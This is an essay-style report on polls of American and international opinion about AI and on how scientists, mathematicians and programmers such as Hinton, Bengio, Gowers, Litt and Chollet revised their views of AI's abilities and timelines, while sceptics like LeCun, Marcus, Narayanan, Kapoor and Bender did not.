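In the second YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Before the poll mentioned any cause, only 43% said they were concerned about human extinction in general. The share concerned about extinction by AI, 46%, should not be higher than that, since extinction by AI is one kind of extinction. Naming a danger seems to make people worry about it, but only while they are answering the question.

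Most voters who think AI is likely to end humanity don't treat it as a top political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, while about 2% thought extinction likely and did rank it there. So about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of all other voters. These numbers are approximate because of rounding, but thinking that AI would probably kill everyone made very little difference to whether someone considered it an important issue.

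People who answer this way may be more consistent than they seem. Some may think the danger is decades away, or that no politician can do anything about it. With only two choices, a voter struggling with rent and medical bills may not choose AI. Others probably said "likely" without meaning it as a forecast, much as people gave dates for AGI without having one in mind. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, suggests the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how strongly Americans would react to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened.

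This poll predates the summer's incidents, so the 6% may be out of date. Low salience also makes the other findings in this section less secure. People who rarely think about an issue have little reason to keep their answers consistent, and a new event or a clear signal from a political party can quickly change those answers.

### The public and the experts

In 2024 Pew asked about 5,400 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts many of the same questions. It recruited the experts, all based in the United States, from authors and speakers at AI conferences.

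| Percentage who | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| Are more excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
| Are more concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Expect fewer jobs because of AI over the next 20 years | 39 | 64 |

Experts know more about the technology, but that may not be the reason for the gap between their views and the public's. They also chose careers in AI, stand to gain from its success, and are better paid and more often male than the general public. Among the experts, men were far more positive about AI than women were. Experts and the public had similar views on regulation, and more than half of each group worried that the government would do too little.

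In 2018, the public expected high-level machine intelligence decades earlier than researchers did. Researchers have since moved their forecasts earlier, towards the public's, but the public has not become more optimistic about AI's effects. In 2024, it was much more pessimistic about them than experts were, and by 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

### Other countries

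American opinion of AI is unusually negative. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries and 16% in South Korea (Jungco, 2025, *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*).

People in other rich countries share some of the unease. YouGov found in December 2023 that 37% of Britons were comfortable with the idea of AI as intelligent as humans, and 26% with AI more intelligent than the average human. In Switzerland, acceptance of AI in decision-making fell clearly between the two surveys conducted before and after ChatGPT's release.

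New AI models reach South Korea at about the same time as the United States, so if capability milestones alone determined how people felt about AI, the two countries' answers should be closer than 16% and 50%. People in each country also judge AI by their own job market, how far they trust companies and the government, and how earlier technologies turned out for them. The 2025 survey compares countries at one moment, so it can't show whether the same milestones have changed opinion in both countries by similar amounts from different starting points.

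## Scientists, mathematicians and programmers who changed their public position

Polls show how many people hold an opinion, but rarely how any one of them came to hold it. Scientists who change their minds in public usually explain why. Anyone can confirm the change by reading what the person wrote before, but the cause is harder to check because no one else could observe it.

### Three pioneers in 2023

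Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. According to Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*, he once estimated that AGI was 30 to 50 years away, but later said it might be only a few. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an earlier interview in which he largely dismissed apocalyptic scenarios. But by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he saw a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years.

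Hinton changed his position mainly because of a comparison between computers and brains. He told Fortune (2023) that the technology behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion connections, about a hundredth of the number in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He concluded that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. Copies of a digital model can also directly exchange what they have learned, while people have to talk to each other, which is far slower.

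Reports differ slightly on when he reached this conclusion. Time (2023) describes a "slow eureka moment" during February 2023. New Statesman quotes him telling a Cambridge audience that he "suddenly" changed his mind. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* says he particularly credited GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March. He may have tried an early version in February, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on one, or GPT-4 may have confirmed what he already thought.

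Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* in August 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. By then he expected it in 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90% confidence.

By his own account, Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible* around 2019, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He followed the reasoning but at first still believed that AI research was on a good course, because the danger seemed so remote. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some. Over the next month or two, its command of language impressed him more and more, and GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning.

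Bengio had spent years trying to give neural networks that ability, and had argued in his papers that they lacked some of the necessary ingredients. He thought GPT-4's improvement had probably come without any fundamental change in design. He was therefore surprised by progress on a problem he knew extremely well, and this made Russell's argument urgent. Explaining his change of mind requires both the argument and the new models.

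Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been a prominent critic of language models. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered with a date. In an interview a year later, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had once thought it would take hundreds of years for machines to approach the human mind. He now said that part of him thought it would take five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

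Hofstadter described AI reaching one goal after another that he had considered unreachable, first in chess, then in Go, translation and poetry, and named no single trigger for his change of position. He was also astonished that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Readers pointed out that a language model feeds each word it produces back into itself, so the process is less one-directional than he supposed.

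Hofstadter's conversion may also have been less sudden than it looked. The introduction to the excerpts says he had been voicing similar fears in private since at least 2014, the year he told a roomful of Google engineers that he was terrified. He may have been hiding his real opinion, as Kuran's theory of preference falsification would suggest, or he may have held both views, since a person can mock what GPT-3 does and dread what its successors will do without contradiction. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports that even after the interview he called it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities.

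### Chollet and his own test

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. In June 2024 Chollet still argued that large language models mostly reapply patterns they have memorised and that scaling them up would not lead to AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on the test.

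That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI could do. He added that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his AGI timeline had shortened from about ten years to five.

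Chollet changed his view of the systems but kept most of his theory. He said o3 succeeded because it searches for a solution while working on each puzzle, which older models did not do. He had been recommending combining neural networks with search before o3 existed, so the explanation doesn't look like an excuse made up afterwards. He had also publicly committed himself to the test, so he could hardly dismiss the score as irrelevant.

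### Mathematicians since 2025

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, has written down his opinion at several stages. In April 2022, he announced a project to program computers to find proofs the way people do (Azerbayev, 2022, *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, confirms the date). In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, he listed reasoning and genuine understanding among the weaknesses of machine learning.

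By 2025 Gowers found language models remarkably good at mathematics compared with what he had expected three years earlier. But in *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, he argued that published proofs hide the thinking that led to them, so models trained on them learn to guess an answer and check it. He predicted that if developers continued with current approaches, progress would level off and models would struggle with research-level problems. In October 2025, GPT-5 proved a statement he needed, which he might have taken an hour to prove himself. In a post quoted in slides by Butterfill, he said that he had crossed "an interesting threshold".

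In May 2026 Gowers made what he called a "fairly large revision". *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes how he gave the model open questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson. One of them concerns how many different sums you can get by adding pairs of numbers from a set of k whole numbers, where a number can also be added to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five sums and {0, 1, 3} gives six. The count always lies between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2, and Nathanson had shown that numbers up to 2ᵏ − 1 are enough to produce every count in that range. Nathanson asked whether smaller numbers would be enough.

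ChatGPT took 17 minutes to show that numbers up to a fixed multiple of k² are enough. For k = 20, Nathanson's limit is 1,048,575, while k² is 400. Gowers then asked about sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had done the main work on that problem. ChatGPT reduced the limit for these sums from exponential to polynomial growth. Rajagopal judged the proof almost certainly correct and said he would have been proud to find its central idea after a week or two. Gowers, who had contributed no mathematics, compared the result to a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis.

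Gowers's 2025 forecast had allowed that models might spot easy arguments experts had missed, so one good result did not strictly refute it. That summer's results were harder to reconcile with it. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, discusses ten major problems that OpenAI said it had solved, including one he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. But he kept part of his earlier diagnosis. He suspects that models succeed by trying a great many approaches and still lack a good mathematician's "nose" for which ones are worth pursuing.

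In February 2025, the number theorist Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, called OpenAI's o3-mini-high "orders of magnitude less useful" than an expert colleague for talking through a problem, in a comment reproduced by Willison. The next month he bet money on his view at the time, against Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of an AI company. Under the terms given in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, AI can write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, without mathematical guidance and for no more than $100,000 of computing each.

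Litt bet against this at odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thought the AI had at most a 25% chance. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him eleven months later saying "I now expect to lose this bet", which implies a chance above 50%. His odds had risen from at most 1:3 to above 1:1, so by Bayes' rule the year's evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of at least 3 for him. He described the revision as slow. That February, mathematicians also ran First Proof, a challenge of ten research questions whose answers were unlikely to be in training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

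Other mathematicians have changed their minds much less. Each August, Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan assesses how useful language models are to his research. Pixton (2025) found them helpful for coding and literature searches but unhelpful for producing proofs. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) says that they now speed up his research by perhaps 15% at most. He finds them good at catching simple mistakes, but not yet much use for solving the problems he cares about. He admires some of the famous results, but points out that they don't show how rarely the models succeed on hard problems. Much of his work is looking for a good formula or description, and he thinks the models are less suited to this than to proving or disproving a given statement.

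A person whose forecast comes true has not changed position, even if their later remarks sound more enthusiastic. AI Beat's *The 2026 prediction* (2026) reports that in 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI in 2026 to be "a trustworthy co-author" when used properly. In 2024 he compared the models then available to a mediocre graduate student, and his recent comments have been far more positive, according to The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research*. Both the 2024 comparison and the recent comments fit his 2023 forecast.

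### Doubts about the proofs

By autumn 2026, announcements of new results were arriving faster than mathematicians could form a considered opinion of them. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) explains that he was preparing a post when he heard that Fermat's Last Theorem had been formalised in Lean, software that checks proofs line by line. The following week he was preparing another when he heard of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. He wrote down his reaction before bed, so he was reacting to the announcement rather than to the proof itself, which specialists would usually need months to check.

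Even a machine-checked proof does not satisfy some mathematicians. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, writes that he is "not nearly impressed" with an OpenAI preprint on the Partition Principle, the subject of one of the oldest open questions in set theory. He has not read the Lean version that ChatGPT wrote and does not intend to. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement and its definitions mean what the announcement claims.

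Others place more trust in the software. A mathematician quoted in skybrian's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) had lost confidence years earlier in how his colleagues handled technical details. When ChatGPT produced a counterexample in May 2026, he first asked whether anyone had formalised it in Lean. Less than a week later, another company's AI had translated the entire paper into Lean.

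A mathematician can doubt one AI proof without doubting AI in general. Pixton once spent days trying to repair three lemmas in a model's argument before replacing them with his own, yet he rated the models more highly than he had the year before. *Proofs and Prompts* (Harvard CMSA summit organizers, 2026) reports that 32 mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026 to discuss how to evaluate and publish research in the age of AI. People can agree that their profession needs new rules and still disagree about how good the models are.

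### Programmers and coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis, advised programmers in July 2025 to keep control of the work and not leave it to agents. In January 2026 he wrote that writing code by hand no longer made sense for most projects, except for fun. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's Claude Code had reproduced changes he had just made to Redis in about 20 minutes, after he gave it the design document for them.

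Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, changed his mind even faster. When he released a small chatbot project called nanochat in October 2025, he said agents had on balance been no help with it. In January 2026 he reported that agents had gone from writing about 20% of his code in November to about 80% in December. He credited a sharp improvement in the models. But he thought the models had rarely seen code like nanochat's, so part of the change may be due to his working on different projects.

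Donald Knuth, perhaps the most eminent living computer scientist, tried ChatGPT in 2023 and decided to leave such systems to others. Häggström recounts in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that in early 2026, AI models solved a problem about cycles in networks that Knuth had been working on but had not yet solved. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions of generative AI.

Scott Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing, describes correcting GPT-5 several times, as he would a graduate student, until it gave him an idea he could use in his own field (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He had got much poorer results from the previous year's models. He still doubted that GPT-5 could write a whole paper that was both correct and good.

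### People who lowered their expectations

Some people have lowered their expectations of AI, including Hinton. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. By then, however, he expected general AI much sooner than he had in 2016.

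The programmer Mike Judge was an early user of AI coding tools and believed they made him about 25% faster. In 2025 he read the results of a METR experiment. Sixteen experienced programmers had expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

To test himself, Judge spent six weeks estimating how long each task would take without AI, then flipping a coin to decide whether to use it. He seemed to be about 21% slower with AI, though he had too few tasks to rule out chance. He concluded that he could no longer trust his impression that AI made him faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so his result is weak evidence about today's agents, but programmers can use his method to check beliefs that feel obvious.

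### The reasons people gave

The table sorts these revisions by the trigger each person named. Beliefs about current ability include how useful the person finds the systems.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Stated trigger | Beliefs that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Before 2023: decades to centuries | 2023: 5–20 years | Problem he knew well, plus an argument | All four |
| Gowers | 2025: progress will level off short of research problems | 2026: thesis-level work in under two hours | Problem he could judge | Current ability, timing |
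| Aaronson | 2024: poor results in his field | 2025: useful help | Problem he knew well | Current ability |
| Knuth | 2023: left it to others | 2026: must revise his opinion | Problem he knew well | Current ability |
| Sanfilippo | July 2025: keep control | January 2026: let agents write most code | Problem he knew well | Current ability |
| Karpathy | October 2025: agents no help | January 2026: agents write 80% of his code | His daily work | Current ability |
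| Pixton | 2025: unhelpful for proofs | 2026: modest help | His daily work | Current ability, slightly |
| Judge | Early 2025: 25% faster with AI | Later in 2025: perhaps slower | His daily work, after reading a study | Current ability, downwards |
| Chollet | 2024: about ten years to AGI | 2025: about five | Test named in advance | Current ability, timing |
| Hinton on radiology | 2016: five to ten years | 2025: wrong about timing | His own forecast failed | Timing, later |
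| Hinton on general AI | Before 2023: 30–50 years | 2025: possibly a few years | Argument | Timing, effects, salience |
| Litt | March 2025: at most 25% | February 2026: over 50% | Accumulated results | Current ability, timing |
| Hofstadter | Decades ago: hundreds of years | 2023: perhaps 5–20 years | Accumulated results | Current ability, timing, salience |

Most of these people cited work they could judge for themselves. That fits the Bayesian account, in which a result most affects people who know how hard it was to achieve. The kind of work they cited also helps explain why most of them changed only their view of what AI can do now, and sometimes of when it will do more. A proof or a working program is direct evidence of ability but little evidence of whether AI will be good for society. Bengio and Hinton also changed their views of AI's effects, and both gave an argument about what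 such abilities would lead to.

Nobody in the table named a harmful incident as the trigger or the opinions of peers as the main reason. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, both camps predicted that a change of mind among people they trusted would change their own views more than almost any event. Peers may matter more than converts admit, since scientists would rather say they examined the evidence than followed a colleague. Gowers is open about his peers' influence, writing that before his own experiment he had been hearing from mathematicians closer to the work that the models were finding arguments people had missed.

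### Problems with relying on these accounts

In the table, 11 of the 13 revisions are towards more capable AI or earlier arrival. By contrast, most of the LEAP panelists who forecast AI's importance twice stayed close to their first answer, and the rest were only somewhat more likely to raise it than to lower it. The table and the panel measure different things, but the contrast suggests that estimating expert opinion from famous conversions would be misleading. Leading scientists rarely make the news for keeping the same opinion. Even the best-known remaining sceptics, such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, get attention mainly by arguing with the converts.

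Press reports can also alter an account. In May 2023 a BBC headline described Bengio as feeling "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, whereas Bengio's own essay describes looking for its failures and becoming impressed over a month or two.

People's own memories of their past opinions are not much more reliable. In a 1973 experiment, George Goethals and Richard Reckman changed students' opinions about school busing through a group discussion, and the students then remembered their earlier opinions as close to their new ones. In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross found the opposite error among students who had taken a study-skills course. The course did little for their grades, but the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.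 People who change their position may therefore understate the change if they see themselves as consistent, or exaggerate it if they see themselves as transformed.

Even someone who remembers their old opinion correctly may be wrong about what changed it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Scientists looking back on months of thought have more evidence about what changed their minds than a shopper has about a quick choice, but they also have more possible causes to consider.

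Money and careers can favour either position. In *AI in mathematics 2026*, kubuondr (2026) says that one mathematician received a Fields Medal and left academia for OpenAI on the same day. The author also has a stake, because he volunteers for a group that campaigns to pause AI development. Gowers calls himself fortunate to have access to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and such access is valuable to a researcher. Chollet has started a company that aims to build AGI, and short timelines may help it attract investors.

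Testimony is more credible when the new opinion is inconvenient for the person giving it. Gowers had funding for a database meant to overcome the limits of current models, and each success of those models weakens the case for the database. Litt said he expected to lose his own money. Bengio describes how painful it is to think that his life's work might be destructive. Their conclusions could still be wrong, but self-interest is a less likely explanation for them.

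### Better evidence of a change of mind

A written forecast protects against faulty memory, provided that it is precise. In March 2023 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström said on a panel that AI might well be able to write a passable doctoral thesis within a couple of years. A professor in the audience took this as a deadline of 2 March 2025, which passed without such a thesis. Häggström explains that he had been describing the early end of the range he considered possible. Because he gave no probability, nobody can say how wrong he was. He was clearer in May 2026, when his best guess was that within 6 to 12 months any PhD student in mathematics would be able to produce an acceptable thesis in a week or less.

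Gowers says he would have no remaining doubt if AI found a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered and far surpassed all earlier results. He admits that it is hard to say exactly what would qualify. He would be judging his own test, as Litt will judge his own bet, and an independent panel would make either verdict more convincing.

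Pixton's method would be easy to extend to a whole mathematics department. Each August, every member could answer his questions, add a few probability estimates and seal the answers until the following year. The record would then include people whose views never changed and people who lowered their expectations. Some members could also flip a coin to decide when to use AI, as Judge did, so they could compare their impressions with a measurement.

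## Experts who remain unpersuaded

A holdout is an informed person who stayed sceptical after milestones that changed their peers' views. The word does not imply a mistake. Holdouts on advanced AI reject different claims, so a result that counts against one holdout's view may be irrelevant to another's. Yann LeCun doubts the method behind today's systems, and Gary Marcus doubts that test scores show reliable intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI can transform an economy quickly, and Emily Bender objects to the word "intelligence".

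| | Claim they reject | What near-perfect scores in research mathematics mean for them | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Larger language models will lead to human-level AI | They weaken his argument about long reasoning but not his argument about the physical world | A language model that learns physical tasks as fast as a child |
| Marcus | High scores show general, dependable intelligence | Little, since he expects models to do best where answers can be checked | Success at eight of ten tasks listed in 2024 |
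| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will transform the economy within a few years | Almost nothing, since they expected tests to fall | Rapid change in output and employment |
| Bender | "Intelligence" is the right description | Nothing | No test score |

### LeCun on language models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to found a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence. He expects machines to match people eventually, but not through large language models.

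In talks during 2025 he made the case with a comparison of data. A large model learns from about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The child has therefore taken in about as much data as the model and has learned how objects move, fall and break. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. Critics answer that consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes add no new information. He replies that a learner needs this redundancy to find patterns.

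He has also argued that language models fail at long tasks because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of going wrong beyond repair, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error, but models trained to reason write many thousands of tokens, notice mistakes and go back, and they have won Olympiad gold that way. This argument has held up worse than his others. LeCun told an Nvidia conference in March 2025 that producing long strings of text was a simplistic way to reason, and that a better system would plan in an internal model of the world.

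*V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes the kind of system he wants. The system learned from more than a million hours of video to predict what would happen next in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot video, it could control robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the system is still far from being able to do housework.

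His forecasts have a mixed record. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that a phone on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use present-day language models at the center of an AI system. That period ends between 2028 and 2030, and as far as outsiders can tell, the strongest systems of 2026 are still built around language models.

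Most of the abilities LeCun says are missing are physical. He asks why no robot can clear a dinner table after being shown once, as a ten-year-old can, and why no car learns to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics does not address either question.

### Marcus on reliability and tests

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In January 2026 he told the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 that AGI could be built this way. He also said that fears of immediate mass job losses were exaggerated, though AI would probably be replacing workers on a large scale in 20 years.

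In February 2026 he set out his view of tests in a reply, written with two colleagues, to a *Nature* essay claiming that AGI had arrived. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that a test isolates one narrow skill and that companies now train on material very like the tests. It also cites an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when evidence was thin, people withheld judgment while the models stayed confident.

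They also argue in their article that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so behaviour alone is no evidence of whether a system has judgement. Taken strictly, this would rule out any test of AGI, but Marcus has agreed to one, so he does not take it that strictly.

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. They include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, learning almost any new video game within hours, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating published proofs into a form that software can check. Three more require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. Both men agree that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

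If AI manages eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage should want at least a 91% chance of winning (20 ÷ 22) to accept those odds, while Marcus needs only 9%, so taking the bet is strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but weak evidence of Marcus's. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

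A system that failed only the three prize-level tasks would score seven, which is not enough for Brundage to win. He could therefore lose even if AI did every task on the list that ordinary adults or experts can do, so a win for Marcus would not show that AGI is absent.

On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was a genuine advance but not proof of AGI, and that he expected it to have trouble with open-ended work in the real world. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in the bet. That may be true by the judges' standards, but two of the tasks look closer to being done than they did before. Astra earned its score on ARC-AGI-3 by playing unfamiliar games without instructions, though these are small puzzles on a coloured grid and the task in the bet covers "almost any new video game". AI systems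 have also translated whole mathematical papers into Lean, though a later clarification of the bet suggests a standard of 20 successes out of 20 papers from different fields.

Independent tests give some support to his doubts about reliability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports results from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. The firm's measured rate of hallucination (stating false things with confidence) fell from 92% for the previous model to 51% for Astra. That is a large improvement, but 51% is still very high. Astra also ranked lower than its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

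Marcus goes further and calls the result vindication. He has long said that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact symbolic shorthand and used it to plan. But he had also said that neural networks would not develop such models without added symbolic machinery. If Astra is an ordinary neural network that learned to write this shorthand, the result supports his view that symbols matter but undermines his view that engineers must build them in. OpenAI has not published enough about the design to show whether it is, as Marcus himself complains.

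### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI will change economies slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish inventing a method from building products on it, and both from the slow process by which organisations change how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to abandon the layout designed around a single steam engine, and then retrain workers and managers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and the longest ones where mistakes are dangerous. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

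Radiology is a good example for them. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. Programming is a harder case, since some leading programmers handed most of their coding to agents within months. This is consistent with the theory, because programmers can easily test code before anyone relies on it, but the theory would be hard to defend if law, medicine and government changed as quickly.

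They take AI seriously, and Narayanan told Persuasion, an online magazine, that individuals, businesses and policymakers should too. He disputes claims that the transformation will take a year or two, which would leave no time for ordinary policy to work. His interviewer objected that a technology on the scale of electricity does not sound normal.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, makes the same point. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI resembles earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the core of their thesis is its account of cause and effect, not the particular effects they foresee. They call it "a very weak claim" that strikes many readers as almost tautological. This answer makes their position safer but less informative, because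 hardly any event could refute a claim that weak.

Their original essay made two riskier predictions, both testable. It predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If a chatbot won debates or raised money for charity in an experiment, the result would be relevant to the prediction about persuasion but wouldn't settle it, because a donor may be acting on her own values.

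*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in late 2025, was written jointly by people from both sides. Both sides expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon but thought it might still fail at mundane tasks. Top scores on FrontierMath in 2026 matched this forecast, so they gave neither side a reason to change its mind about the economy.

### Bender on the word "intelligence"

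Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, such as transcribing speech, sorting job applicants and generating text. When one kind works well, they argue, the shared name makes the others seem more credible, even though good transcription software is no evidence that a program can fairly decide who gets a loan. They also object that the term "general intelligence" comes from a tradition of IQ testing whose promoters used it to rank races.

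A critic can accept all of this and still worry about the systems. A program that can find holes in a bank's security is just as useful to a thief whether people call it intelligent or, as Bender prefers, a machine for extruding text. Her point is stronger when someone uses the word "intelligent" to argue for something, for example to excuse a company from responsibility for what its product "decided".

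One of Bender's predictions has turned out to be wrong. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller imagined someone with only some sticks asking for help against a bear, and argued that a system trained only on text would not give a useful answer. GPT-2 did produce nonsense, but later chatbots give sensible advice. Her wider thesis is that text alone cannot give a system meaning, however good its answers look. Better answers don't refute this thesis, because it is a philosophical claim that test scores cannot settle.

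### How sceptics' forecasts have turned out

Rodney Brooks, who designs robots and used to direct MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, keeps the longest public record. In January 2018 he made dozens of dated predictions about robots, AI, cars and space travel, and he has checked them every new year since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Many take the form "no earlier than", so an early arrival would prove him wrong. For example, he predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048.

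One of his successes shows how much the result depends on who judges the prediction. He predicted that the "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted language models as fulfilling this. They did come to dominate the field when he said something would, but they are a form of deep learning.

Marcus also grades his own predictions, and in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Some were clear, such as that AGI would not arrive that year, but others, such as that GPT-5 was underwhelming, depend on who is judging. Predicting that something dramatic won't happen within a year is also usually safe, though it deserves credit when a prominent person has predicted the opposite, as Elon Musk had. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus set his list against Musk's forecast that AI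 would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025.

Sceptics were also more accurate about office agents, which several companies had promised for 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a menu on a property website. Karpathy, who is not a sceptic, said that the industry had been "overpredicting". But Marcus told Newport that the underlying technology would never deliver on the promises, and one year of poor results is weak evidence for that claim. Soon afterwards, Karpathy was relying on coding agents for most of his work.

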